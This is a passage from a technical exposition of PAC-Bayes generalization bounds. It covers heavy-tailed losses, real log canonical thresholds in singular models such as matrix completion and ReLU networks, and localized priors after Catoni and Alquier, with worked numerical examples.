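Holland acknowledges that this ratio may grow with n, which could worsen the rate and, in the worst case, even destroy consistency, and attributes the problem to the change of measure.

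A different order of steps avoids the ratio. Holland's ψ satisfies

−log(1 − u + u²/2) ≤ ψ(u) ≤ log(1 + u + u²/2).

If we set s = 1/ω, taking exponentials and expectations gives

E exp(±ωn[T(θ) − T_ψ(θ)]) ≤ exp(nω²M/2)

for both signs, with no third moment. This holds only at the ω that defines the truncation, but the four-step proof uses only that one value. For the Gibbs posterior Π_ψ with weights exp(−ωnT_ψ), the forward inequality and a fixed comparison now give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

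∫T dΠ_ψ ≤ ∫T dρ + [KL(ρ‖φ) + 2 log(2/δ)]/(ωn) + ωM.

In the running example with M = 1, the best ω gives a margin of 0.0756 above the best predictor's risk, exactly twice the margin for a loss in [0,1]. Two finite moments are therefore enough for a population-risk bound of order 1/√n that depends on δ only through a logarithm.

To get a rate of 1/n, we would have to truncate the excess loss instead. If E[Δ_θ²] ≤ K R(θ), the same inequalities for ψ show that ψ(ωΔ_θ)/ω satisfies both halves of Wang and Yang's condition at that ω, with L = K. Squared loss with heavy-tailed labels can satisfy this second-moment condition. But Δ_θ contains the loss of the unknown θ*, and because ψ is nonlinear, that loss no longer cancels from the Gibbs weights.

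*Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) avoids a fixed reference by comparing each θ with many competitors θ′. It gives the competitors their own prior and replaces the empirical risk with a soft maximum over them. The resulting high-probability bound on the squared Hellinger distance to the true distribution contains a divergence from each of the two priors. Syring and Martin's clipping also needs no reference predictor, because it caps the total loss, but its rate is slower than 1/n.

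## The population integral in regular models, matrix completion and ReLU networks

In the bounds for unbounded losses, the complexity term is −log Z(γ), where γ is proportional to n. For M predictors and a uniform prior, it is at most log M. With continuous parameters we have to calculate it, and in many models it is much smaller than we would expect from the number of parameters.

### Prior mass near the minimum

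With R again denoting excess risk, the layer formula for the empirical integral also holds for the population integral:

Z(γ) = ∫₀^∞ γ exp(−γr) φ(R ≤ r) dr.

The weights γ exp(−γr) integrate to 1 and have mean 1/γ, so Z(γ) averages the prior mass φ(R ≤ r) over levels r of typical size 1/γ. If about one millionth of the prior mass lies on predictors with excess risk below 1/γ, then −log Z(γ) is roughly log(1,000,000) ≈ 14.

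A lower bound on this mass gives an upper bound on −log Z. Suppose that for some constants c, v and r₀ the prior satisfies

φ(R ≤ r) ≥ c r^v for all r between 0 and r₀.

This is a prior-mass condition. Syring and Martin's assumption about the set G is of the same kind, with an additional limit on the variance. Restricting the integral to predictors with R ≤ r gives Z(γ) ≥ exp(−γr) φ(R ≤ r), and at r = v/γ this becomes

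−log Z(γ) ≤ v log(eγ/v) + log(1/c) for γ ≥ v/r₀.

We can insert this into the fixed-comparison bound under the two-sided moment condition. If the condition allows ω = 1/L, then for large enough n, with probability at least 1 − δ,

∫R dΠ_n ≤ (2L/n) · [v log(1.5en/(Lv)) + log(1/c) + 2 log(2/δ)].

The exponent v takes the place of a dimension, and the rate is (v log n)/n.

### One parameter, two parameters and a product

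Let θ have a uniform prior on [−1, 1] and let R(θ) = θ². The mass of the interval where θ² ≤ r is √r, so the condition holds with v = 1/2 and c = 1. For large γ the integral is close to a Gaussian one, and

−log Z(γ) ≈ ½ log γ + 0.12.

Now take two parameters with a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]² and let R = a²b². This is the excess risk of the regression function abx when the true function is zero and x has mean square 1. The risk is minimal on the whole cross where a = 0 or b = 0, and

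φ(R ≤ r) = √r · [1 + ½ log(1/r)].

The exponent of r is 1/2, as for a single parameter. The logarithm comes from the centre of the cross, where both parameters are small and each can vary more freely. For large γ,

Z(γ) ≈ 0.443 (log γ + 1.96)/√γ.

The next table adds R = a² + b², for which the minimum is a single point.

| Excess risk | Prior mass with R ≤ 0.0001 | −log Z(10⁴) | −log Z(10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
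| θ² | 0.0100 | 4.73 | 7.03 |
| a²b² | 0.0561 | 3.01 | 4.96 |
| a² + b² | 0.00008 | 9.45 | 14.06 |

The product model has two parameters, but its complexity term is smaller than that of the one-parameter model.

The functions θ² and a² + b² are examples of regular models, which have a unique minimiser θ* and a positive definite matrix J of second derivatives there. Laplace's approximation replaces R by ½(θ − θ*)ᵀJ(θ − θ*), which for d parameters gives

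−log Z(γ) ≈ (d/2) log(γ/(2π)) + ½ log det J − log φ(θ*),

where φ(θ*) is the prior density at the minimiser. The leading term (d/2) log n is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which statisticians use to compare models. In singular models, such as a²b², the matrix J is not invertible or the minimiser is not unique, and the approximation fails.

### The real log canonical threshold

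Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers both kinds of model. It uses the zeta function

ζ(s) = ∫R(θ)^s dφ,

first for complex s with positive real part. If R is analytic and the parameter space is compact, the function extends to the whole complex plane except for poles at negative rational numbers. The real log canonical threshold λ is minus the largest pole, and the multiplicity m is the order of that pole. For R = θ² the integral is 1/(2s + 1), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For R = a²b² it is 1/(2s + 1)², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Half the parameter count would be 1.

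The pole determines the exponent in the prior-mass condition. If φ(R ≤ r) equals r^v on [0, 1], then ζ(s) = v/(s + v), which has its pole at −v. In general, the prior mass behaves like a constant times r^λ (log(1/r))^(m−1) for small r.

Most excess risks are not products of powers, but a change of coordinates can make them so. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees finitely many coordinate systems, called charts, in which

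R = S(u) · u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

where S never vanishes, and in which the Jacobian determinant is |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| times another non-vanishing function. Geometers call this a normal crossing form. The zeta function then splits into one-dimensional integrals of u^(2ks+h), each with a pole at s = −(h + 1)/(2k). Therefore λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and charts, and m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that attain it.

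Geometers find such charts with blow-ups, substitutions that separate the directions in which a singular point can be approached. Wang and Yang give the example R = (x² + y²)z². Setting y = x·y₁ turns R into x²z²(1 + y₁²), with Jacobian |x|. The coordinate x has k = 1 and h = 1, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and z has k = 1 and h = 0, which gives 1/2. Exchanging x and y gives the same values, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

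Two rules often make the charts unnecessary. Hirose (2023), in *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, states them for functions of separate groups of parameters with independent priors. The threshold of a sum is the sum of the thresholds. The threshold of a product is the smaller of the two thresholds, and when they are equal, the multiplicities add. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives an example from a small neural network, with R = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Taking c′ = ab + c as a new parameter gives c′² + a²b⁴. The first term has threshold 1/2 and the second has threshold 1/4, the smaller of 1/2 for a² and 1/4 for b⁴. Therefore λ = 3/4, whereas half the parameter count is 3/2. Watanabe finds the same value of λ with four charts.

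The threshold λ is at most d/2 if the prior has positive density around a minimiser. Jeffreys' prior does not meet this condition at singular parameters, because its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is zero there. Hirose notes that λ is then at least d/2, so the singularities no longer bring it below that value.

### Why the remainder is not random

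For a fixed model, the population integral satisfies

−log Z(n) = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + C₀ + (a term that tends to zero).

The bounds multiply n by a constant, which changes only C₀. Theorem 5 of Wang and Yang uses this expansion to turn the previous section's population-risk bound into a rate of (λ log n)/n.

Watanabe's original expansion is of the marginal likelihood, which contains the empirical log loss. The expansion has the same two logarithmic terms, plus the sample loss of the best parameter and a remainder that converges in distribution to a random variable. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, from November 2026, still states the expansion with this kind of remainder.

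A one-parameter calculation shows where the randomness comes from. Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a population with squared loss, Gaussian noise of variance σ² and a nearly flat prior. If u is the distance from the true mean, then

nR_n = nu² − 2√n·uξ,

where ξ is the sum of the n noise terms divided by √n. Integrating exp(−ωnR_n) over u gives the population integral multiplied by exp(ωξ²). Its negative logarithm therefore contains −ωξ², which changes from sample to sample. At the Bayesian learning rate ω = 1/(2σ²), this is minus half of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. In a regular model with 1,000 parameters, the corresponding remainder has mean −500 and standard deviation 22.

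In singular models, ξ becomes a random function on the resolved parameter space. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, writes the remainder as the logarithm of an integral that contains ξ. The theory gives its limiting distribution but no explicit bound for a given n and δ.

Wang and Yang replace R_n with R before using the geometry, so the integral in their bound is not random. In expectation, the same replacement follows directly from Jensen's inequality, which Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) use in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* to bound the expected negative log marginal likelihood by the entropy term plus −log Z(n).

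C₀ is non-random and does not depend on n, but it can still be very large because it may depend on the number of parameters, the prior and the true distribution.

The threshold also depends on the unknown truth. A learner can estimate it from samples, because the mean excess risk under the population Gibbs measure φ_γ is close to λ/γ for large γ. (Catoni's dimension, used in the next section, is the maximum over γ of γ times this mean.) Watanabe proves that the average total log loss under a posterior with learning rate 1/log n has the same leading terms as the negative log marginal likelihood, including λ log n. Exact calculation is harder. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for every polynomial with rational coefficients, but only in two variables.

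### Matrix completion

In matrix completion, a learner sees noisy values of some entries of a d₁ × d₂ matrix M* and has to estimate the rest. A recommender system does this with users as rows, films as columns and ratings as entries. The usual assumption is that M* has a low rank r. Wang and Yang draw each of the n observed positions uniformly at random and fit M = UV, where U is d₁ × H and V is H × d₂. The learner does not know r and chooses some H above it. With squared loss, the excess risk is the mean squared error per entry,

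R = ‖M − M*‖²/(d₁d₂),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries.

The model is singular. Inserting an invertible H × H matrix and its inverse between U and V leaves M unchanged, and the H − r unneeded directions can vanish in several ways. Theorem 6 gives

λ = ½ min over t of { r(d₁ + d₂ − r) + t(d₁ − r) + (H − r − t)(d₂ − r − t) }, for t = 0, 1, …, H − r.

Each part of the formula counts equations. The first term is the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices. Once the model has matched M*, the leftover block of U times the leftover block of V must be zero. If the leftover block of V has rank t, restricting it to that rank requires (H − r − t)(d₂ − r − t) equations, and making the product zero requires another t(d₁ − r). The value of t that requires the fewest equations determines λ, and m is the number of values of t that attain this minimum.

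Solving for the best t, with q = H − r + d₂ − d₁, gives four cases.

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| H ≤ r + d₁ − d₂ | (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2 | 1 |
| H ≤ r + d₂ − d₁ | (Hd₁ − Hr + d₂r)/2 | 1 |
| H above both limits, q even | (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2 − q²/8 | 1 |
| H above both limits, q odd | (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2 − (q² − 1)/8 | 2 |

The last row corrects a sign error in the printed theorem, which has q² + 1 where the proof gives q² − 1. For d₁ = d₂ = 100, H = 9 and r = 2, the proof gives λ = 535, while the printed formula gives 534.75. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe first computed these thresholds in 2005 for a regression model with the same structure. Hirose restates their result as a minimum, and Aoyagi's later formula for linear networks also gives 535.

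With 1,000 rows, 10 columns, H = 8 and r = 2, λ is 1,032, whereas half the parameter count is 4,040. A learner who knew the rank and set H = 2 would have λ = 1,008, so the six extra directions add only 24. The increase is small because the leftover block of V has only 48 entries, and setting them to zero makes the product of the leftover blocks zero whatever the much larger block of U contains.

The reduction is smaller for a square matrix. With d₁ = d₂ = 100 and H = 10, half the parameter count is 1,000, and λ depends on the true rank as follows.

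| True rank r | λ with H = 10 | λ with H = r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 487.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 582 | 198 |
| 5 | 722 | 487.5 |
| 10 | 950 | 950 |

At r = 2, not knowing the rank almost triples λ.

Adding parameters can also reduce λ. Aoyagi's formula covers products of any number of matrices. If we insert a 10 × 10 matrix W between U and V in the example with r = 2, the parameter count rises from 2,000 to 2,100, but λ falls from 582 to 230. Setting an 8 × 8 block of W to zero now removes the eight unneeded directions. This takes 64 equations, which add 32 to the λ of 198 for known rank.

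### The constant in the matrix bound

Wang and Yang describe their bounds as "substantially tighter than classical complexity-based bounds". For the coefficient of log n this is true in both examples. The theorem also contains a constant, C₁, which they state as being of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, plus terms that depend on M*. In the square example with r = 2, H²(d₁ + d₂) is already 20,000 before the logarithm, while λ log n is about 8,000 at n = 1,000,000. The end of the proof gives an explicit value, whose largest term is

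9(H − r + 2)²(d₁ + d₂ − r) log(2rd₁d₂).

This is about 1.9 million in the square example. The term λ log n would catch up with it at n ≈ 10^1409. Since λ is at most H(d₁ + d₂ − r)/2, the constant dominates whenever

log n < 18(H − r + 2)² log(2rd₁d₂)/H.

Even for H = 3, r = 2 and a 100 × 100 matrix, the right-hand side is 572, so the constant dominates at any practical sample size.

Most of the 1.9 million comes from rounding. The proof bounds Z from below by integrating over a small box in one chart. Reaching that chart takes eight blow-ups, and at each one the proof bounds the risk by d₁d₂ = 10,000 times a simpler expression. After eight steps the bound on the risk has grown by a factor of 10³², which has the same effect as multiplying n by 10³² and adds 582 × 73.7 ≈ 43,000 to the constant. Shrinking the box at each step adds about 17,600, and smaller terms bring the total to 64,000. The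 proof then replaces these terms with simpler, larger ones, which raises the total to 1.9 million.

The theorem therefore gives no useful bound here at realistic sample sizes. Suppose all matrix entries lie in [−1, 1] and the noise has σ = 1, so L = 36 and the best prefactor is 144/n. At n = 1,000,000, or 100 observations per entry, the bound on the mean squared error is about 270. With the unrounded constant it is still above 10, although the error can never exceed 4.

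The large constant is a product of the proof, because a direct count of prior mass avoids it. Let the prior be uniform on [−1, 1] for every entry of U and V, restricted to matrices M with entries in [−1, 1]. Assume that M* = U*V*, where U* has r columns and neither factor has an entry above 1/2 in absolute value. We use a comparison distribution ρ with independent entries:

- The first r columns of U and rows of V are uniform within s of U* and V*.
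- The remaining H − r rows of V are uniform within s′ of zero, and the remaining columns of U keep their prior distribution.

For small enough s and s′, every matrix that ρ generates has entries in [−1, 1]. All the errors have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so

∫R dρ ≤ rs²/6 + rs⁴/9 + (H − r)s′²/9,

KL(ρ‖φ) ≤ r(d₁ + d₂) log(1/s) + (H − r)d₂ log(1/s′).

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, −log Z(γ) is at most γ∫R dρ + KL(ρ‖φ). The next table uses the best s and s′ for γ = 1,000,000.

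| | 1,000 × 10, H = 8, r = 2 | 100 × 100, H = 10, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the parameter count | 4,040 | 1,000 |
| λ | 1,032 | 582 |
| λ log n at n = 10⁶ | 14,258 | 8,041 |
| Largest term of C₁ | 6.2 million | 1.9 million |
| Direct bound on −log Z(10⁶) | 7,199 | 5,166 |

The direct bound is below λ log n, so the true constant must be negative at this γ. The coefficient of log γ in the direct bound is half the number of entries that ρ restricts, 1,040 in the first example and 600 in the second. The resolution of singularities lowers the first coefficient by less than 1% and the second by 3%.

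With the sharper moment constants from the previous section (ω = 1/4, prefactor 10.2/n), the direct count bounds the mean squared error for the square matrix by 0.052 at n = 1,000,000, with probability at least 0.95. This supports Wang and Yang's view that the population integral is a good measure of complexity in this model, although their explicit constant makes this hard to see.

### ReLU networks

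A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function max(t, 0), applied to each coordinate. Its excess risk is not an analytic function of the weights, so Watanabe's theory does not apply directly. Nagayasu and Watanabe bound the integral using prior mass instead, and Theorem 7 of Wang and Yang combines their result with the PAC-Bayes bound.

The theorem assumes that the true regression function is itself a ReLU network, with layer widths H₁*, …, H_N*, and that the fitted network is at least as deep and wide. The leading term of the complexity is then at most λ̄ log n, where

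λ̄ = ½ Σ H_k*(H_{k−1}* + 1), summed over all layers after the input.

This is half the number of weights and biases in the true network, regardless of the fitted network's size. If the smallest network that realises the truth has 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and 1 output, it has 5 × 11 + 1 × 6 = 61 parameters, so λ̄ = 30.5. Half the parameter count of a fitted network with 100 hidden units would be 1,201/2 = 600.5.

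In the proof, Nagayasu and Watanabe construct a set of networks whose excess risk is at most a constant divided by n. The weights that reproduce the true network must lie within about 1/√n of their correct values, so each contributes a factor of n^(−1/2) to the prior mass. The redundant weights need only stay in ranges that do not shrink with n. For example, a redundant hidden unit can have a bias so negative that it outputs zero for every input, so its other weights hardly matter. Extra layers can pass positive signals through a range of invertible matrices, which the last layer undoes.

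Switching off a unit in this way requires bounded or non-negative inputs. For general inputs, such as Gaussian ones, Nagayasu and Watanabe keep the redundant units in the first hidden layer active and make their outgoing weights small instead. This adds H₃*(H₂ − H₂*)/2 to the bound, which in the example is 95/2 = 47.5 and raises the bound from 30.5 to 78. Wang and Yang state only the smaller value, which is right in their setting because their theorem assumes that all admissible networks have uniformly bounded outputs, and in practice this requires bounded inputs. They suggest bounding the outputs by restricting the weights to a compact set, but that is not enough when the inputs are unbounded.

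### What redundant units cost

Theorem 7 contains a constant C₂ that does not depend on n, but Wang and Yang do not say how it depends on the fitted network. In Nagayasu and Watanabe's proof, the constant includes the logarithm of the volume in which the redundant weights can vary.

We can calculate this part for the network with 100 hidden units. Let the inputs lie in [0, 1]¹⁰, and let every weight and bias have a uniform prior on [−1, 1]. A hidden unit outputs zero for all inputs if its bias plus the sum of its positive weights is at most zero. This has prior probability 0.0101, so each redundant unit adds log(1/0.0101) ≈ 4.6 to the complexity term. The 95 redundant units add 437, slightly more than λ̄ log n, which is 421 at n = 1,000,000. Any 5 of the 100 units can be the non-redundant ones, but this reduces the complexity term by only log(75 million) ≈ 18.

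The constant in this calculation grows in proportion to the width. With 1,000 hidden units it is about 4,600, eleven times λ̄ log n. Counting parameters would still give a much larger value, because each redundant unit has 12 parameters, which would add 6 log n ≈ 83 in a regular model.

The fitted network also affects the bound through L = 32B² + 4σ², where B is the largest possible output. If the only restriction is that all weights lie in [−1, 1], a hidden unit can reach 11 and the output can reach 1,101, so L is about 39 million. To keep L moderate, the learner has to restrict the prior to networks whose outputs stay below a fixed B. This restriction does not reduce Z as long as the comparison networks satisfy it.

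The assumption that the truth is a ReLU network is hard to justify for real data. Nagayasu and Watanabe note that their inequality also holds if some network approximates the true distribution with a KL divergence that is small compared with 1/n. Otherwise the approximation error remains, and a larger true network would reduce it but increase λ̄. The moment condition is also a difficulty, because Wang and Yang verify it for squared loss only when the model contains the regression function, and the usual alternative, a convex set of predictors, does not cover ReLU networks of fixed width.

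Smooth activation functions have no flat region where a unit outputs exactly zero. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds λ for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and an analytic activation such as swish, t/(1 + exp(−t)). With 10 inputs, 1 output and 100 hidden units, when the true network has 5 hidden units, the bound is 55/2 + 95/2 = 75, compared with 550 for half the parameter count. Each of the 95 redundant units adds 1/2, as it does for ReLU networks with general inputs.

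With a single input, the redundant units add much less. Kurumadani's calculation allots the redundant input weights, here 95, to the non-zero terms in the activation's Taylor series, starting with the lowest degree. Each term uses as many weights as its degree, which for swish means 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The 95 weights cover 10.2 terms, and each term adds 1/2 to the bound. Adding 5 for the ten weights of the true units gives λ ≤ 10.1, whereas half the parameter count is 100. Because the degrees rise steadily, the number of terms covered grows only like the square root of the number of redundant units.

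## Removing the logarithm with a prior centred on low population risk

With continuous parameters, the population-risk bounds so far are of order (λ log n)/n. The risk itself often has no such logarithm. In the earlier linear regression with d inputs, for example, the average excess risk of the Gibbs posterior was proportional to d/n. The logarithm appears because the prior covers all of Θ while the posterior concentrates around the best parameters as n grows. Catoni removes it by localization, which changes the prior used in the proof but not the learner's algorithm.

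### A prior that depends on the unknown distribution

The prior must not depend on the sample, but it may depend on the distribution that generated the sample, even though the learner does not know it. If the learner computes ρ from the sample by some fixed rule, the prior with the smallest average divergence is the mean posterior ρ̄ = E[ρ], the mixture of the posteriors from all possible samples. For any other prior φ,

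E KL(ρ‖φ) = E KL(ρ‖ρ̄) + KL(ρ̄‖φ).

The first term is the mutual information between the sample and a parameter drawn from ρ, and no choice of prior can reduce it. According to Tim van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014), David McAllester called ρ̄ "Langford's prior" because John Langford apparently noticed around 2000 that it was optimal.

Estimating a population mean under squared loss shows how much a flat prior increases the divergence. With Gaussian noise of variance 1 and ω = 1/2, the Bayesian value, the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/n. Its centre also varies between samples with variance 1/n, so the mean posterior is a Gaussian around the true mean with variance 2/n. When this mean posterior is used as the prior, the average divergence is ½ log 2 ≈ 0.35 at every sample size. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the divergence is 3.9 at n = 10,000 and 6.2 at n = 1,000,000.

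The mean posterior is hard to work with in general, so Catoni replaces it with a population Gibbs measure φ_γ, whose density with respect to φ is exp(−γR)/Z(γ). He expected the best γ to be smaller than β, because a mixture of posteriors is more spread out than the individual posteriors. In the example, the mean posterior equals φ_γ with γ = β/2, except at the edges of the flat prior.

Inserting the density of φ_γ into the definition of the divergence gives

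KL(ρ‖φ_γ) = KL(ρ‖φ) + γ∫R dρ + log Z(γ).

Since Z(γ) is below 1, its logarithm is negative and offsets part of KL(ρ‖φ). The new term γ∫R dρ is a multiple of the quantity we want to bound, so we can move it to the left-hand side.

### A rate of 1/n in expectation

Alquier applies this idea under the Bernstein condition with constant K, for a loss in [0,C] and β = n/max(2K, C). The proof of the 1/n bound rested on the inequality E exp(β[R(θ)/2 − R_n(θ)]) ≤ 1 for each θ. We now average it over φ_γ instead of φ, change the measure and expand the divergence, which gives

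(½ − γ/β) E∫R dΠ_n ≤ E[∫R_n dΠ_n + KL(Π_n‖φ)/β] + log Z(γ)/β.

The square bracket contains the original prior φ, so the ordinary Gibbs posterior still minimises it, and the learner never needs to know φ_γ. Exchanging the expectation and the infimum as before bounds the bracket's mean by −log Z(β)/β. With γ = β/4 the result is

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ (4/β) log(Z(β/4)/Z(β)).

Alquier's Theorem 4.7 states the same bound as an infimum:

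E∫R dΠ_n ≤ inf over ρ of { 3∫R dρ + 4 max(2K, C) KL(ρ‖φ_{β/4})/n }.

To turn this into a rate, we need to know how large R is on average under φ_γ. Catoni defines a dimension for this purpose:

d_φ = sup over γ of γ∫R dφ_γ.

If d_φ is finite, the mean excess risk under φ_γ is at most d_φ/γ at every γ. Choosing ρ = φ_{β/4} makes the divergence in Theorem 4.7 zero, and Alquier's Corollary 4.8 follows:

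E∫R dΠ_n ≤ 12 d_φ max(2K, C)/n.

The bound contains no log n, but its constant 12 is larger than necessary. By the temperature identity, log(Z(γ)/Z(β)) is the integral of ∫R dφ_b over b from γ to β, which is at most d_φ log(β/γ). The ratio form of the theorem therefore gives 4 log 4 ≈ 5.5 instead of 12. The next table uses d_φ = 5 and K = C = 1. The unlocalized bound uses Alquier's estimate −log Z(β) ≤ d_φ log(eCβ/d_φ).

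| Bound on expected excess risk | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocalized | 0.0158 | 0.00025 |
| Corollary 4.8 | 0.0120 | 0.00012 |
| Ratio form | 0.0055 | 0.000055 |

For large γ, the product γ∫R dφ_γ tends to the real log canonical threshold λ, so d_φ is at least λ. Both λ and d_φ are 1/2 for R = θ² with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], and for R = a²b² on the square. In the second case, we can fix b and apply the one-parameter result to a.

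λ and d_φ can differ when the prior covers a few good predictors and many bad ones. Suppose one of 1,000 equally weighted predictors is optimal and the others all have the same positive excess risk. Then λ = 0, because Z(γ) tends to 1/1,000, not zero, but d_φ = 4.4. The maximum that defines d_φ occurs at the temperature where φ_γ begins to concentrate on the best predictor. Catoni's general upper bound on d_φ is the negative logarithm of the prior mass on the minimisers, which here is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

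For a finite Θ, we can also use Theorem 4.7 without the dimension. Alquier takes ρ to be the point mass on θ* and obtains

E∫R dΠ_n ≤ (4 max(2K, C)/n) · log Σ exp(−βR(θ)/4).

Predictors whose excess risk is well above 4/β contribute little to the sum. In the running example with K = C = 1, if ten of the 1,000 predictors, including θ*, have excess risk below 0.01 and the rest have more, the bound is at most 0.0018, compared with 0.0028 without localization. If only θ* is below 0.01, the bound is at most 0.000003. But if all 1,000 have almost the same risk, the bound rises to 0.0055, twice the unlocalized value.

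### A high-probability version under the two-sided condition

Wang and Yang's Theorem 5 gives a bound that holds with high probability but contains a λ log n term. We can localize the bound by using φ_γ as the prior in the forward step and a different population Gibbs measure as the fixed comparison in the reverse step.

The first half of the two-sided moment condition, averaged over φ_γ, gives with probability at least 1 − δ/2, for every ρ,

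(1 − ωL/2)ωn∫R dρ ≤ ωn∫R_n dρ + KL(ρ‖φ_γ) + log(2/δ).

We expand the divergence, move γ∫R dρ to the left and set ρ = Π_n:

[(1 − ωL/2)ωn − γ]∫R dΠ_n ≤ { ωn∫R_n dΠ_n + KL(Π_n‖φ) } + log Z(γ) + log(2/δ).

The expression in braces is a minimum over all distributions, so its value at φ_γ′ is at least as large. We take γ′ = (1 + ωL/2)ωn. Since φ_γ′ does not depend on the sample, the second half of the condition gives, again with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

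ωn∫R_n dφ_γ′ ≤ γ′∫R dφ_γ′ + log(2/δ).

Adding KL(φ_γ′‖φ) to both sides turns the right-hand side into −log Z(γ′) + log(2/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

[(1 − ωL/2)ωn − γ]∫R dΠ_n ≤ log(Z(γ)/Z(γ′)) + 2 log(2/δ),

for any γ below (1 − ωL/2)ωn. Setting γ = 0 recovers the earlier bound with a fixed comparison. The log ratio is at most d_φ log(γ′/γ), and for a fixed model it approaches λ log(γ′/γ) as n grows. If γ is a fixed fraction of ωn, the ratio γ′/γ does not depend on n, and the rate is 1/n.

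For the regression example with B = σ = 1, L = 36 and ω = 1/36, take λ = 5, n = 100,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = ωn/4. Then γ′/γ = 6, and the asymptotic value of the bound is

(5 log 6 + 2 log 40)/694 ≈ 0.024.

Theorem 5 gives 0.088 plus 0.00144 times its constant C₀. Part of C₀ is negative because the argument of Z is n/48 rather than n. Including that part lowers 0.088 to 0.060, a fairer figure for comparison. The next table includes the same correction but omits the rest of C₀, which depends on the model and the prior.

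| n | Theorem 5 | Fixed comparison | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.438 | 0.270 | 0.235 |
| 100,000 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0044 | 0.0024 |

At n = 10,000, localization hardly matters. A smaller γ works better in this example, and γ = ωn/10 lowers the value at n = 100,000 from 0.024 to 0.019. The sharper moment constants for ω = 1/4 have a much larger effect, giving 0.0034 with γ = 0.02n.

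A regular model with ten parameters has λ = 5. In the linear regression, its average excess risk at ω = 1/36 would be about 190/n, or 0.0019. The localized bound of 0.024 is about twelve times larger, but this factor does not grow with n.

Localization also cancels the constant C₀, because C₀ appears in both log Z(γ) and log Z(γ′). In the ReLU example, 95 redundant hidden units added 437 to the complexity term. With the prefactor of Theorem 5, this would add 0.63 to the bound at n = 100,000. But the cancellation is asymptotic and requires the expansion of log Z to be accurate at γ. For a finite sample, we need an upper bound on Z(γ) as well as a lower bound on Z(γ′). A prior-mass condition bounds Z only from below, and using the trivial bound Z(γ) ≤ 1 reintroduces the logarithm. Catoni's dimension avoids this problem because it limits the mean risk at every temperature, but nobody has calculated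 it for the matrix and ReLU models of the previous section.

### Catoni's local deviation bounds

Catoni proved high-probability local bounds for the 0-1 loss in section 1.3.4 of his monograph. The derivation above follows the same plan, but Catoni uses exact coin-flip moments and, to match them, applies a slightly non-linear function to the risk in the localized prior. He also combines the two exponential moments by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives 2 log(1/δ) instead of 2 log(2/δ). The same step would lower 0.024 to 0.022 in the regression example.

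The main difference is that his right-hand side is empirical. Let T and T_n again be the total population and empirical risks, and let Π^γ be the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature γ. The densities of φ_γ and Π^γ give

KL(ρ‖φ_γ) = KL(ρ‖Π^γ) + γ∫(T − T_n) dρ + log( ∫exp(−γT) dφ / ∫exp(−γT_n) dφ ).

The last term does not depend on ρ, and by the Donsker–Varadhan formula it is at most γ∫(T_n − T) dφ_γ. We can bound this integral as for any fixed comparison. Using Hoeffding's inequality for a loss in [0,C], we obtain a simple version of his result. For β > γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every ρ satisfies

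∫T dρ ≤ ∫T_n dρ + [KL(ρ‖Π^γ) + (β² + γ²)C²/(8n) + 2 log(2/δ)]/(β − γ).

The learner can compute every term, even though the reference distribution Π^γ depends on the same sample. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) uses Bernstein's inequality to derive a bound of the same form for learners who choose actions and observe rewards.

Suppose one of the 1,000 predictors has empirical risk 0.10, the others have 0.50, and ρ is the point mass on the best one. At γ = 25, Π^γ puts 96% of its weight on that predictor, so the divergence falls from 6.9 to 0.04. With β = 795, the margin is 0.0199, compared with 0.0223 for the linear bound. With a million predictors, all but one with empirical risk 0.50, the margin is 0.0204 at γ = 45 and β = 815, compared with 0.0290 for the linear bound. But if all 1,000 predictors have nearly the same empirical risk, Π^γ is almost uniform, so the bound includes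 a second log(2/δ) with no real reduction in the divergence, and the margin at γ = 25 is at least 0.027.

Catoni gives a numerical example with n = 1,000, a minimum empirical risk of 0.2, 99% confidence and an empirical dimension of 10. The empirical dimension is defined as d_φ is, with the empirical risk in place of the population risk. His posterior has β = 693, and the localized prior corresponds to γ = 95. The unlocalized values below come from his formula at the same β.

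| | Linear bound | Non-linear bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocalized | 0.391 | 0.355 |
| Localized | 0.372 | 0.332 |

Localization lowers the bound by about 0.02, and keeping the exact non-linear form lowers it by about 0.04. A simplified corollary with γ = 100 and β = 200 gives 0.475, worse than all four. Catoni remarks that unlocalized bounds are still interesting in their own right, and that localized ones replace them only when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the model.

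### Bounding the divergence of the Gibbs posterior itself

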